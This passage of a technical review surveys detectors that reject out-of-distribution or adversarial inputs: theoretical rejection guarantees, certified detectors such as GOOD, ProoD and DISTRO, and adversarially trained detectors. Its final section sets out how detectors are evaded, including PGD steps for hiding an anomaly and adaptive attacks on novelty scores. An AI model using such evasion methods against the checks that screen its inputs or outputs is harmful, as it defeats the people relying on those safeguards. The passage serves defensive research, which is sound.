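The bound holds even if the opponent knows the training data, the true rule, h and the algorithm, and replaces any of the normal test inputs with others of its choosing. The opponent can influence what the algorithm rejects only by affecting which rules the algorithm chooses. A class of finite VC dimension can divide the inputs in relatively few ways, and the proof covers all of them at once.

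No theorem of this kind can limit the share of test inputs that the learner rejects, because an opponent who replaces all of them with foreign inputs may leave nothing safe to answer. But the rejected share can exceed the limit for normal inputs by at most the share that the opponent replaced. If the opponent replaces 20% of the test inputs in the example, the algorithm rejects at most 25.4% of them.

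The guarantee can require more data than ordinary learning, where an error of ε takes roughly d/ε examples. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that under arbitrary shift some classes need on the order of d/ε² training inputs and as many test inputs.

They also tested the idea on handwritten letters. For each of eight letters, they took one example that their classifier got wrong and made 3,000 copies, each with one pixel slightly changed. They mixed these with an equal number of normal letters. SelectiveNet, an existing network that learns from training data alone when to abstain, had an error rate of 77% on the mixture. A simplified version of their own method, which trains a classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs, reached low error while rejecting few normal letters.

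### Training a classifier to spot foreign inputs

Rejectron has to find the rule in a class that makes the fewest mistakes on arbitrary labelled data, which is NP-hard even for some very simple classes. Slice-and-Dice, the algorithm in Kalai and Kanade's *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021), needs only a "reliable" learner, which finds a rule that catches as much as possible with almost no false alarms. The algorithm trains a classifier and splits the inputs by whether the classifier labels them "yes" or "no". Within each part, it repeatedly trains a reliable rule to tell test inputs from normal ones, and rejects whatever the rule classifies as test inputs.

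Splitting the inputs by the classifier's label is necessary. Suppose each rule labels points "yes" on one side of a line through the centre of a compass and "no" on the other, and the training data contain only east, labelled "yes", and west, labelled "no". The test inputs also include north and south, whose labels the training data do not determine. Every rule gives opposite points opposite labels, so no rule can flag both north and south while accepting east and west. But if the classifier labels east and north "yes", then within that part a rule whose "yes" side is centred on north-west can flag north without flagging east.

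Such a rule exists whenever the classifier makes many mistakes on the test inputs. Among the inputs that the classifier labels "yes", the mistakes are those that the true rule labels "no". The true rule labels nearly all the normal inputs in this group "yes", so reversing it separates the mistakes from normal data.

Kalai and Kanade prove that a class is learnable in this setting exactly when it is reliably learnable. One such class consists of parities, rules that give the label "yes" when an odd number of certain unknown bits of the input are 1. If the learner knows the labels of 110 and 011, it can work out the label of 101, because adding the two inputs bit by bit, without carrying, gives 101. It rejects every input that it cannot build from training inputs in this way, so its answers are never wrong, however hard the opponent searches. With 100-bit inputs and 10,000 examples, it rejects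 at most 1% of normal inputs on average.

Conjunctions are rules that output "yes" when certain bits are all 1. Although they look just as simple, an efficient learner for them under arbitrary shift would also efficiently learn DNF formulas, which are conjunctions joined by "or". Whether DNF formulas can be learned efficiently has been an open question since 1984.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

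Designers can avoid some of this difficulty by assuming more about normal data. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, assume that normal inputs follow a known, well-behaved distribution, such as the standard Gaussian, and let the learner reject the whole test set. For any test distribution, if the learner accepts, its classifier must have an error of at most ε on that distribution. If the test inputs follow the same distribution as normal inputs, the learner must accept with high probability.

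One method averages products of a few coordinates over the test inputs and rejects the set if any average is too far from its value for normal data. Otherwise it fits a low-degree polynomial to the training labels and uses it to classify. The method works for labeling rules that lie between two low-degree polynomials with a small average squared gap on normal data. The squared gap is also a polynomial, so its average must be small on any test set that passes the check. An opponent can easily match the averages without matching the whole distribution, but then cannot cause many errors.

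For linear rules whose boundary passes through the origin, the running time is polynomial in the number of dimensions and in 1/ε. Some classes are much harder. If the "yes" region is convex and normal inputs are Gaussian, the time must grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, whereas the exponent for ordinary learning grows only as the square root of that number.

An opponent who replaces a small share of the test inputs may get the whole set rejected, which could itself be a successful attack. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn a learner that rejects whole sets into one that rejects single inputs, provided it works whatever the distribution of normal inputs. Suppose the learner accepts 99% of sets of 100 normal inputs but only 49% of sets of 100 test inputs. If we replace normal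 inputs with test inputs one at a time, the acceptance rate drops by 50 points over 100 steps, so at least one step lowers it by half a point or more. That step gives a very weak test for a single input.

The algorithm combines many such tests to divide the input space into regions. It rejects regions that contain almost only test inputs, uses the learner's classifier where the learner accepts, and can answer anything in regions that test inputs rarely reach. The conversion also means that rejecting whole sets is no easier in general than rejecting single inputs. Without assumptions about normal data, rejecting whole sets is at least as hard for linear rules as learning DNF formulas. A learner that can ask for the correct labels of inputs it chooses can avoid this obstacle for linear rules.

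Other recent work improves speed and error bounds for particular distributions of normal inputs. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that rejects individual inputs when the labels follow a DNF formula with s conjunctions and normal inputs are uniformly random strings of d bits. Its running time is d raised to a power of order log²s, compared with about √s before. Among inputs with the same predicted label, the algorithm looks for a polynomial that is much larger on test inputs than on normal ones, and rejects the inputs where the polynomial is largest.

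The error bound also rises sharply when labels are imperfect. If the best rule disagrees with 0.1% of the training labels and the designer allows 5% of normal inputs to be rejected, those disagreements alone add four percentage points to the bound.

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, reduces another part of the bound. If there is no shift and the best rule is wrong 5% of the time, the standard guarantee for accepted test sets allows 15% error, and the new one allows 10%. He also proves that, for linear rules and Gaussian inputs, the required computation grows as the dimension raised to a power that increases at least as fast as 1/ε for algorithms that use data only through averages, including gradient descent. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends Rejectron to sequences of decisions, where a system that imitates an expert can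 stop when its environment changes.

### What the guarantees leave out

The methods that answer with labels all guarantee few wrong answers, but they don't guarantee a flag on every novel input. Suppose a machine is safe within an unknown range of temperatures, and the training data include a safe reading at 50 degrees and unsafe ones at 70 and 80. Rejectron will label 10,000 degrees "unsafe" rather than abstain, because any range that contains both 50 and 10,000 also contains 70. This is the right answer for an operator who wants correct labels, but a conservative concept like the one Taylor and colleagues want for screwdrivers should exclude such an input because it is strange.

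Rejectron acts as a novelty detector when the label is "normal" or "anomalous" and all the training inputs are normal, as in the example of the missing point. But its guarantee concerns the share of wrong answers. In that example, the opponent can send 500 copies of y among 10,000 test inputs without triggering a rejection. The guarantee is therefore useful against spam, where the harm depends on volume, and much less useful against an optimizer that succeeds if one catastrophic input passes.

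The guarantees also depend on the learner deciding what to reject after the opponent has chosen the test inputs. If the operator reuses a rejection rule and the opponent learns it, the opponent can concentrate on inputs the rule still gets wrong, so the operator has to run the algorithm again on each new batch. This is practical for a daily review of uploaded images but not for a system that must act on each input immediately.

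The requirement of a finite VC dimension rules out few classes in principle, but it is restrictive in practice because the bound needs so much data when the dimension is large. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, which is modest for a neural network, the bound of Goldwasser and colleagues falls to 10% only with about 6.7 billion training inputs and as many test inputs.

Finally, the guarantees require one fixed rule to determine the labels. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a legal definition of prohibited images may change between training and use. Some methods tolerate a little disagreement between the rule and the labels, but nobody can measure the disagreement on test inputs without their labels. Even a little disagreement also weakens the guarantees a lot. If the best rule is wrong on 2% of both training and test inputs, no learner can guarantee that its error rate and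 its rejection rate on normal inputs are both below 5%.

### Missing information and simple rules

Access to test inputs helps only if the detector can distinguish safe from harmful ones. In the single-author preprint *Removable Defects*, Qian (2026) distinguishes two reasons a detector may fail. A detector with an observation defect receives only a reduced version of each input, which omits the difference between safe and harmful inputs. A detector with a capacity defect receives the full input but comes from a class of rules that is too simple.

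If a machine sorts pills with a black-and-white camera and harmful pills differ from safe ones only in colour, every pill produces the same image. A detector that accepts 90% of safe pills therefore also accepts 90% of harmful ones. Studying the whole batch first does not help, because it does not reveal which pills are harmful. If the images preserve a little of the difference, the gap between the two acceptance rates is at most the total variation distance between the distributions of safe and harmful pill images.

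Qian also calculates when such a detector stops being worth using. Suppose an accepted safe pill earns 1, sending a pill to a human inspector costs 1, and up to 1% of pills are harmful. If accepting a harmful pill costs more than 199, the best policy is to send every pill to the inspector.

A detector has a capacity defect if, for example, it can flag readings above some limit or below some limit, but not both. Suppose normal readings lie between 40 and 60, and the opponent will send either 10 or 90. Whichever side the designer picks in advance, the opponent can use the other. A designer who sees the test inputs first can pick the correct side. According to Qian, this is how Goldwasser and colleagues avoid the impossibility results. Their assumption of one fixed rule excludes the pill case, because no rule based on the camera's image can give two identical images different labels.

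Qian's model assumes that the opponent moves only once and that tasks arrive independently, so its prices are illustrative. The result about equal acceptance rates holds without either assumption and has a two-line proof.

A designer with some labelled anomalies can often identify a detector's defect by training a strong classifier on the same features, as Reiss and colleagues did with images of cars and faces. If the classifier also fails, the features may have lost the information, and the designer should change the detector's input before collecting more test inputs.

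## Certified robustness of out-of-distribution detectors

Certification is a way to calculate whether small changes to a particular anomaly can get it past a particular trained detector. Most certified detectors flag inputs on which a classifier has low confidence, meaning a low top class probability. For an anomaly z and a perturbation radius ε, the certificate is an upper limit on the classifier's confidence at every input within ε of z. With ten classes, confidence is lowest at 10%, when all classes are equally probable, so a certificate near 10% is about as good as possible.

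### Guaranteed AUROC

The worst-case AUROC is the AUROC after an attacker has moved every anomaly to the point of highest confidence within its radius. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a large network, but researchers can bound it from above and below. Running an attack gives an upper bound, because a stronger attack might exist. Replacing each anomaly's confidence with its certified upper limit gives a lower bound, the guaranteed AUROC, and no attack within the radius can push the detector's AUROC below it.

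Suppose three normal images have confidences of 95%, 90% and 60%, and two anomalies have 30% and 50%. Every normal image outranks every anomaly, so the AUROC is 100%. An attack raises the anomalies to 40% and 70%, so the normal images outrank them in only five of the six pairs, and the AUROC falls to 83%. The certified upper limits on the anomalies' confidences are 50% and 92%. At those limits, the normal images would outrank the anomalies in four pairs, for an AUROC of 67%. The worst-case AUROC lies between 67% and 83%.

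### Confidence far from the data

Even without an attacker, a classifier's confidence can approach 100% as an input moves away from the training data. Most image classifiers are ReLU networks, in which each unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if the sum is negative. Such a network is linear within each of finitely many regions. An input that moves outward along a straight line eventually stays in one region, where the class scores change at constant rates. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, the gap between the top class and the others grows without limit. If there are ten classes and the gap grows from zero by 0.5 per unit of distance, the confidence is at least 94% after 10 units and 99.96% after 20.

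Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that, under a very mild condition, a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 100% as an input is scaled up in almost every direction. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only postpones this. Hein and colleagues also multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Real images have bounded pixel values, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. But when the enlarged noise images were clipped to the valid range, about 99% of them still received a confidence above 95%.

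A classifier can avoid the problem by comparing two densities. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, fitted one mixture of 100 Gaussians to normal images and another to a huge collection of miscellaneous photographs. Let r be the normal density at an input divided by the density of the other mixture, c the classifier's probability for a class, and K the number of classes. The corrected probability is

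(r·c + 1/K) / (r + 1).

The Gaussians for normal images are narrower than those for other photographs, so r approaches zero far from the data and every class probability approaches 1/K. For example, suppose the data are one-dimensional and both Gaussians are centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for normal data and 2 for other photographs. If the classifier is always 100% confident and there are ten classes, the corrected confidence is 70% at 0, 38% at 2 and 10.4% at 4.

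This formula also gives a certificate. For every input within distance 1 of the point 4, the normal density is at most its value at 3, and the other density is at least its value at 5. These two bounds limit the confidence to 40%. The true maximum is 16%, so the certificate is valid but loose.

Meinke and Hein drew 200 images of uniform noise, found the largest region around each where their method certified a confidence of at most 11%, and attacked several detectors within those regions. A Mahalanobis detector for CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 100% on plain noise and 0% after the attack. Their method's AUROC stayed at 100%, and its classifier had an error rate of 5.8%, compared with 5.6% for an ordinary classifier.

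The certified regions are ellipsoids shaped by the variation in the training images. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) considers an attacker who may change every pixel value by up to ε. It shows that an ellipsoid containing all such changes is so large that the certificate becomes worthless, even for noise. The ellipsoid method also gives no useful guarantee for anomalies that resemble normal images.

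### Interval bounds

Bitterwolf and colleagues instead used interval bound propagation, which follows the range of possible values through the network layer by layer. Suppose an input has two values, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.1. The network has two units, a = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ + x₂), and its score a − b is higher for inputs that look normal.

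| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| a | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| b | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| a − b, by interval bounds | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| a − b, in reality | −0.5 | 0.1 |

The highest a occurs at the highest x₁ and the lowest x₂. The interval bound on a − b combines the highest a with the lowest b, although the highest a requires x₁ = 0.7 and the lowest b requires x₁ = 0.5. If the detector accepts scores above 0.2, no attack can succeed here, but the interval bound cannot prove this.

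This slack builds up with every layer, and for an ordinary deep network the bounds are useless. But they are easy to calculate and depend smoothly enough on the weights for gradient descent to shrink them. GOOD, the training method of Bitterwolf and colleagues, uses this. For each training anomaly, it bounds the difference between the scores of every pair of classes over all perturbations within the radius, then adjusts the weights to reduce the largest bound. If no class score can exceed another by more than 1, the confidence with ten classes is at most 1/(1 + 9e⁻¹), or 23%. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, a GOOD network trained on CIFAR-10 has a certified confidence limit of 22.7%.

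GOOD learns from normal images and from 50 million small photographs that serve as anomalies. Some of these photographs show cats, trucks and other CIFAR-10 subjects, and forcing low confidence on them also lowers confidence on normal images. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore applied the worst-case penalty only to the anomalies with the lowest upper limits on confidence, for example the easiest 80%.

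GOOD loses little accuracy on house numbers or digits. Its CIFAR-10 classifier was 90.1% accurate, while a classifier trained with interval bounds to withstand changes of 2/255 to normal images reached 71.2%. Tramèr's theorem does not rule out this gap, because GOOD only has to keep its confidence low on anomalies and doesn't have to label perturbed normal images correctly.

### A certified detector beside an ordinary classifier

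Interval bounds still force GOOD to use shallow networks, and a shallow classifier is less accurate than the best deep ones. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, removed this restriction by dividing the work between two networks. In their system, ProoD, a small certified network estimates the probability d that an input is normal, and an ordinary deep classifier gives the class probabilities c. The combined probability of a class is

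d·c + (1 − d)/K.

Since c is at most 1, the combined confidence cannot exceed d·(K − 1)/K + 1/K, whatever an attacker does to the deep classifier, so only d needs a certificate. With ten classes, if d stays below 30% throughout the radius, the confidence stays below 37%.

The small network's last layer has only negative weights. The inputs to that layer are never negative, and far from the data at least one of them almost always grows without limit, which drives d to zero. This prevents the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues found in ordinary networks.

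The two networks also compensate for each other's weaknesses. Training on miscellaneous photographs gives the deep classifier low confidence on unperturbed anomalies, even when d is high. If an attacker raises the classifier's confidence, the limit on d still holds.

Training weights normal images and attacked anomalies equally, which makes d low even for many normal images. Meinke and colleagues compensate by adding a constant Δ to the small network's output, which multiplies the odds that an input is normal by e^Δ. For CIFAR-10, Δ is 3, so the odds rise twentyfold. The maximum confidence for a normal image with d = 60% rises from 64% to 97%. But the certified limit for the anomaly in the last example also rises, from 37% to 91%. The designer therefore has to trade performance on ordinary anomalies against the strength of the guarantee.

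### Averaging over noise

Interval bounds require a network built for them. Randomized smoothing works with any network, because it replaces the output with its average over many noisy copies of the input. Let p be the average probability of a class when the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If an attacker moves the input a straight-line distance r, the average is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ).

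The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Noise around the original input and noise around the moved input are two known distributions. Among all functions with values from 0 to 1 that average p over the original noise, the lemma identifies the one with the highest average over the moved noise. This function equals 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other, and the formula above gives its average over the moved noise. With σ = 0.25 and p = 20%, a move of 0.1 can raise the average to at most 33%, and a move of 0.25 to at most 56%. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that the guarantee applies to any bounded function, so a designer can use it for other novelty scores.

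A smoothing certificate is much weaker against attackers who may change every value a little. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01 moves it a distance of 0.55. If the smoothing noise has σ = 0.12, that is 4.6 standard deviations, and a smoothed confidence of 20% could rise to 99.99%. The certificate weakens less when an attacker controls only a few values. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) adds noise only to the features that an intruder can change. With ten such features, changing each by 0.01 moves the input a distance of only 0.03.

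Smoothing also needs many runs of the network for each input. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy drops sharply if the network was not trained on noisy images. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) places a diffusion model, a network trained to remove Gaussian noise, in front of the classifier. Their system, DISTRO, combines this denoiser with ProoD's two networks.

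DISTRO protects normal images much better than ProoD. After attacks that changed each value by at most 2/255, it classified 73% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 3% for ProoD. For anomalies, Franco and colleagues report a second kind of guaranteed AUROC based on smoothing, which is 89% for DISTRO and 52% for ProoD. It is doubtful that this number guarantees anything. Their theorem limits the smoothed confidence after a move shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) to

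p + √(2/π)·Φ⁻¹(p),

provided that p is above one half. The limit exceeds 100% once p passes about 66%. Images with p below one half receive a score of zero, even though the theorem does not cover them. They rank both normal images and anomalies by this limit. Because the limit rises with p, the ranking is the same as ranking by smoothed confidence, apart from the ties at zero. The figure therefore seems to measure how well smoothed confidence separates unperturbed images. ATOM, a detector trained on perturbed anomalies without any certificate, reached 97% on this measure and 45% under an actual attack that changed each value by up to 0.01.

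### Guarantees from 2020 to 2023

The table uses only interval-bound guarantees, where the attacker may change each value by up to the radius. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes that do not overlap with those of CIFAR-10. GOOD dates from 2020, ProoD from 2021 and DISTRO from 2023.

| Method | Normal images | Anomalies | Radius | Classifier accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked | Guaranteed AUROC |
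|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD | Digits | Clothing | 0.3 | 98.7% | 100% | 96.5% | 78.0% |
| GOOD | Digits | Letters | 0.3 | 98.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |
| GOOD | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 96.3% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| GOOD (easiest 80%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| ProoD | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 95.0% | 89.8% | 46.8% | 46.1% |
| ProoD | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.01 | 95.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |
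| ProoD | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 77.2% | 76.6% | 17.4% | 17.3% |
| ProoD | ImageNet animals | Flowers | 0.01 | 97.3% | 96.9% | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| DISTRO | CIFAR-10 | Several collections | 0.01 | 95.5% | 98.7% | 83.2% | 59.5% |

The house-number result is excellent because house numbers look very unlike other photographs. The GOOD network that separates digits from letters almost perfectly has a guaranteed AUROC of 3.3%, so performance on ordinary anomalies does not reliably predict the guarantee. ProoD's guaranteed performance is nearly equal to its performance under attack, so its interval bounds are tight and no stronger attack could reduce its performance much further.

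Several of the guaranteed AUROCs are below 50%, the AUROC of a score that ignores the image, whatever the attack. They are still better than the AUROCs of ordinary classifiers and of training with miscellaneous photographs alone, which fell below 3% on CIFAR-10 under the same attacks. But few operators would rely on them. Franco and colleagues also calculated the share of attacked anomalies that each detector is guaranteed to catch at a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images. Averaged over several collections that include artificial noise, it is about 28% for GOOD and zero for ProoD and DISTRO.

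DISTRO has almost the same guarantee as ProoD on these collections because it uses the same certified network. Its attacked AUROC is higher, at 83% compared with 64%. That gain is less certain because, as Franco and colleagues acknowledge, the denoiser's randomness makes standard attacks much less effective.

### Newer certificates

Work in 2025 and 2026 seems to have focused more on reducing the computation that certificates require than on raising the guarantees for image anomalies. One approach limits a network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. The product of the layers' largest amplifications is an upper limit on this constant. Ten layers that each amplify changes threefold could amplify them 59,049 times, so designers build layers that amplify by a factor of at most 1. According to the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), such a network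 provides its guarantee in a single run, the least computation currently known.

*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) shows that the designer of a detector with a known Lipschitz constant can calculate a certified AUROC from the scores of unperturbed inputs. If the constant is 1, an attacker with a radius of 1 can lower an anomaly's score or raise a normal input's score by at most 1. The AUROC under attack is therefore at least what it would be if every anomaly's score dropped by 2 and the normal scores stayed the same, as in the earlier ten-input example.

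*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) applies the same reasoning to altered normal images. To change a label, an attacker must first erase the correct class's lead, and can build a lead for the wrong class only with the change that remains. If the radius allows a total change of 5 and the original lead was 3, the wrong class can lead by at most 2, so a detector that flags every lead of 2 or less catches the attack. For ordinary pretrained networks, the method uses approximations of this detector.

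*Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) gives a certificate that does not depend on a small radius. Its network learns boxes around normal data, encodes each input by the boxes it falls into, and reconstructs the input from that encoding. An input outside every box has an almost empty encoding, so its reconstruction must be close to one fixed output. In the tests, the reconstruction of every such input stayed within the certified bound. These inputs therefore have a large reconstruction error if they are far from the fixed output, with no upper limit on that distance. An attacker could still try inputs near the fixed output. The certified version had an average AUROC of 85.1%, compared with 90.8% for the uncertified version.

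Some recent methods are robust in tests but lack a comparable guarantee. Stoica and colleagues (2026) proposed a detector that combines the median score over noisy copies of an input with how much those scores vary, and they tested it with gradient attacks. The smoothing formula does limit the median by itself, since moving an input by σ, the standard deviation of the noise, can raise the median no higher than the 84th percentile of the original noisy scores. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) reports measured AUROCs for changes of 0.001 to 0.004, well below ProoD's radius. Its method averaged 86.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 85.8% for a nearest-neighbour detector.

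### Outside the certified regions

A certificate applies to the original anomaly, which the operator never sees. If an attacker submits an altered image and the network is confident about it, the operator cannot tell whether the original was a normal image or an anomaly with a good or poor certificate. The guaranteed AUROC predicts a detector's performance only if future anomalies resemble the tested ones and attackers stay within the radius.

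The certified regions are tiny. A region with radius 0.01 around a CIFAR-10 image fills about 10^−5219 of the space of possible images, so certificates for a million anomalies still cover practically none of it. An attacker with a free choice of input can start from an anomaly that nobody tested. Meinke and colleagues considered an AUROC in which the attacker also picks the single best anomaly from the collection, but rejected it as uninteresting because one anomaly with high confidence would bring it close to zero. That is reasonable for comparing detectors, but this AUROC is the relevant measure against an unrestricted search, such as the planner that Taylor and colleagues imagine.

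The strength of the guarantees depends on the anomalies used in training. Karunanayake and colleagues stress that these need to be representative of what the detector will encounter. ProoD's small network for CIFAR-100 was trained with photographs of everyday scenes as anomalies, and it rated smooth random noise as more normal than real CIFAR-100 images about 70% of the time. The full system separated this noise from normal images with an AUROC of 98.9%, because the deep classifier gave the noise low confidence, but its guaranteed AUROC was only 9.0%. The certificate was still correct, but its upper bound on the confidence an attacker could reach was higher than the confidence for most normal images.

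A detector with a certified false-positive rate can still miss most anomalies under attack. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested such a detector by moving anomalies towards their nearest normal examples. The certificate held throughout, and the average false-positive rate stayed between 4% and 6%. The detection rate fell from 61.5% without the attack to 21.6% when the anomalies had moved a quarter of the way, and to 0.4% at three quarters of the way.

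## Adversarially trained detectors and the attacks that tested them

On CIFAR-10, certified detectors guarantee AUROCs between 42% and 60% at a radius of 0.01. Some detectors without a guarantee have reported AUROCs of about 70% under attacks with three times that radius. They rely on adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed images that an attack recomputes as the network changes. The evidence that these detectors are robust is that attacks have failed to break them, so the strength of that evidence depends on how strong the attacks were.

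### Attacking the score in both directions

An end-to-end attack targets the number on which the detector bases its verdict. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which needs access to the network's weights. To hide an anomaly at a radius of 8/255, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the radius.
2. Calculate for each pixel value whether a small increase would raise or lower the novelty score.
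3. Move every value one small step in the direction that lowers the score.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than 8/255 from the original or outside the valid range, and return to step 2.

An attacker can lower an anomalous image's score so that it passes the detector, or raise a normal image's score so that it gets flagged. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates both attacks with a self-driving car. In an outlier attack, a perturbed mailbox passes the detector and the classifier labels it a stop sign. In an inlier attack, the detector rejects a real stop sign and the car does not stop.

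Many papers report the AUROC after attacks on both normal and anomalous inputs. In the earlier ten-input example, lowering every anomaly's score by two points reduced the AUROC from 84% to 66%, and raising every normal input's score by two points has the same effect. Doing both reduces it to 46%, as if the attacker had attacked only the anomalies with twice the radius.

A detector whose AUROC falls below 50% under attack does worse than a score that ignores the input, but this may not show how it performs against an attacker with only one aim. A smuggler, for example, wants to hide contraband and has no reason to make other people's luggage look suspicious. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) use a two-sided attack, which alters both normal and anomalous inputs, for their main results, but they consider one-sided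 attacks more realistic.

### Attacking the classifier by mistake

An attack on a classifier is designed to produce a wrong label, and the resulting image may leave the novelty score almost unchanged. Testing a detector on such images therefore gives little evidence of how well it would withstand an attacker who also knows the detector. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner demonstrated this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) by bypassing ten published methods for detecting perturbed images. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues broke thirteen more defences, not all of them detectors, although the defences' inventors had already tested them with adaptive attacks.

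The mistake persists in work on out-of-distribution detection. OSAD, a defence from 2020, trains on perturbed normal images and learns to reconstruct the clean versions. The original evaluation used attacks on the classifier. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues did the same on CIFAR-10, classification accuracy fell to 41.9%, but the detector's AUROC fell only from 82.7% to 81.3%. When they instead attacked the novelty score of the normal images, accuracy was 77.7% and the AUROC fell to 54.4%.

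Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, tested four standard detectors, including top-class confidence and a Mahalanobis distance, against attacks that included the detector's score in their objective. The attacks perturbed CIFAR-10 images by up to 8/255 to make the classifier give a chosen wrong label without triggering the detector. With thresholds that flagged about 5% of normal images, 98% to 100% of the successful attacks passed each detector.

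Their own detector is a second network, the verifier, which measures how strongly it supports the classifier's label. It is trained on images that fool both the classifier and the current version of the verifier. With this training, 57% of attacks got past it. In a separate comparison, removing the adaptive part of the training raised the share of successful attacks from 54% to almost 100%.

The improvement did not carry over to a different kind of perturbation. Under an attack that limited the straight-line distance to 3.0, 96% of the images passed. That limit also allowed a larger change, since altering all 3,072 values by 8/255 moves an image only 1.74. The test therefore does not separate the effect of the new metric from that of the larger radius.

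Gursoy and Mansard (2026) are unusually clear in *TriScore* about what their attacks can show. TriScore adds a novelty score to an existing classifier by combining three signals: the overall size of the class scores, how close the input seems to be to a decision boundary, and how much the prediction changes when the image is flipped or cropped. In the main test, the detector has to distinguish unperturbed ImageNet photographs from ones perturbed by ten attacks that target only the classifier.

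TriScore had the best average AUROC of 16 methods on each of four networks, but the averages were only 62% to 72%. Catching 95% of the perturbed photographs would have meant flagging 71% to 89% of the normal ones. The benchmark also scores flagging a perturbed photograph as correct, whereas Chen and colleagues argue that a detector should accept a slightly perturbed stop sign because it is still a stop sign.

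Gursoy and Mansard also designed an adaptive attack. At each step, it computes one gradient that increases the classifier's error and another that lowers the TriScore, then rescales both to the same length before combining them so that neither dominates. The denominator in one part of the score is awkward to differentiate, so the attack recalculates it at every step but treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. Gursoy and Mansard state that TriScore does not withstand this attack. Many of the resulting images also evaded several standard scores that the attack had not targeted.

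### Adversarial training with outliers

Adversarial training for classification uses only normal images, so it does not expose a detector to anomalies, attacked or not. ALOE, the method of Chen and colleagues, therefore adds a large collection of miscellaneous photographs, called outliers, to the training data. At each training step, PGD searches around every normal image for the perturbation that most reduces the probability of the correct class, and around every outlier for the one that moves the class probabilities furthest from equal. The network learns to give the correct class for the perturbed normal images and equal probabilities for the perturbed outliers, so its confidence can serve as the novelty score.

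Ten steps of PGD at a radius of only 1/255 were enough to defeat standard detectors, which showed why adversarial training was necessary. The attack raised the error on anomalies by more than 95 percentage points for OE, a detector trained on unperturbed outliers. ALOE, which is adversarially trained, improved the AUROC under attack by up to 58 points on CIFAR-10.

ATOM, another method from the same group, selects informative outliers from a large pool and perturbs only those. It therefore trains the network to detect anomalies altered to look normal, but not to accept normal inputs altered to look anomalous.

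Azizmalayeri and colleagues retested these and other defences at 8/255. They also trained the baseline defences at that radius, so training on smaller changes does not explain their failures. The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as normal data, averaged over eight other image collections. HAT is an adversarial training method for classifiers and uses no outliers. ATD is the researchers' own method.

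| Detector | Perturbed images in training | No attack | Normal images attacked | Anomalies attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large pretrained network with Mahalanobis distance | None | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | Outliers | 98.3% | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% |
| ALOE | Normal images and outliers | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| OSAD | Normal images | 82.7% | 54.4% | 55.4% | 25.1% |
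| HAT | Normal images | 82.1% | 61.3% | 64.8% | 41.5% |
| ATD | Normal images and outliers | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

All the earlier defences fell below 50% when the attacker perturbed both kinds of image. The paper's title is based on this result, which depends on the two-sided attack and on the radius. ALOE, OSAD and HAT stayed slightly above 50% against either one-sided attack. At 4/255, HAT scored 63.3% and OSAD 53.5% even under the two-sided attack, while ALOE fell to 37.3%.

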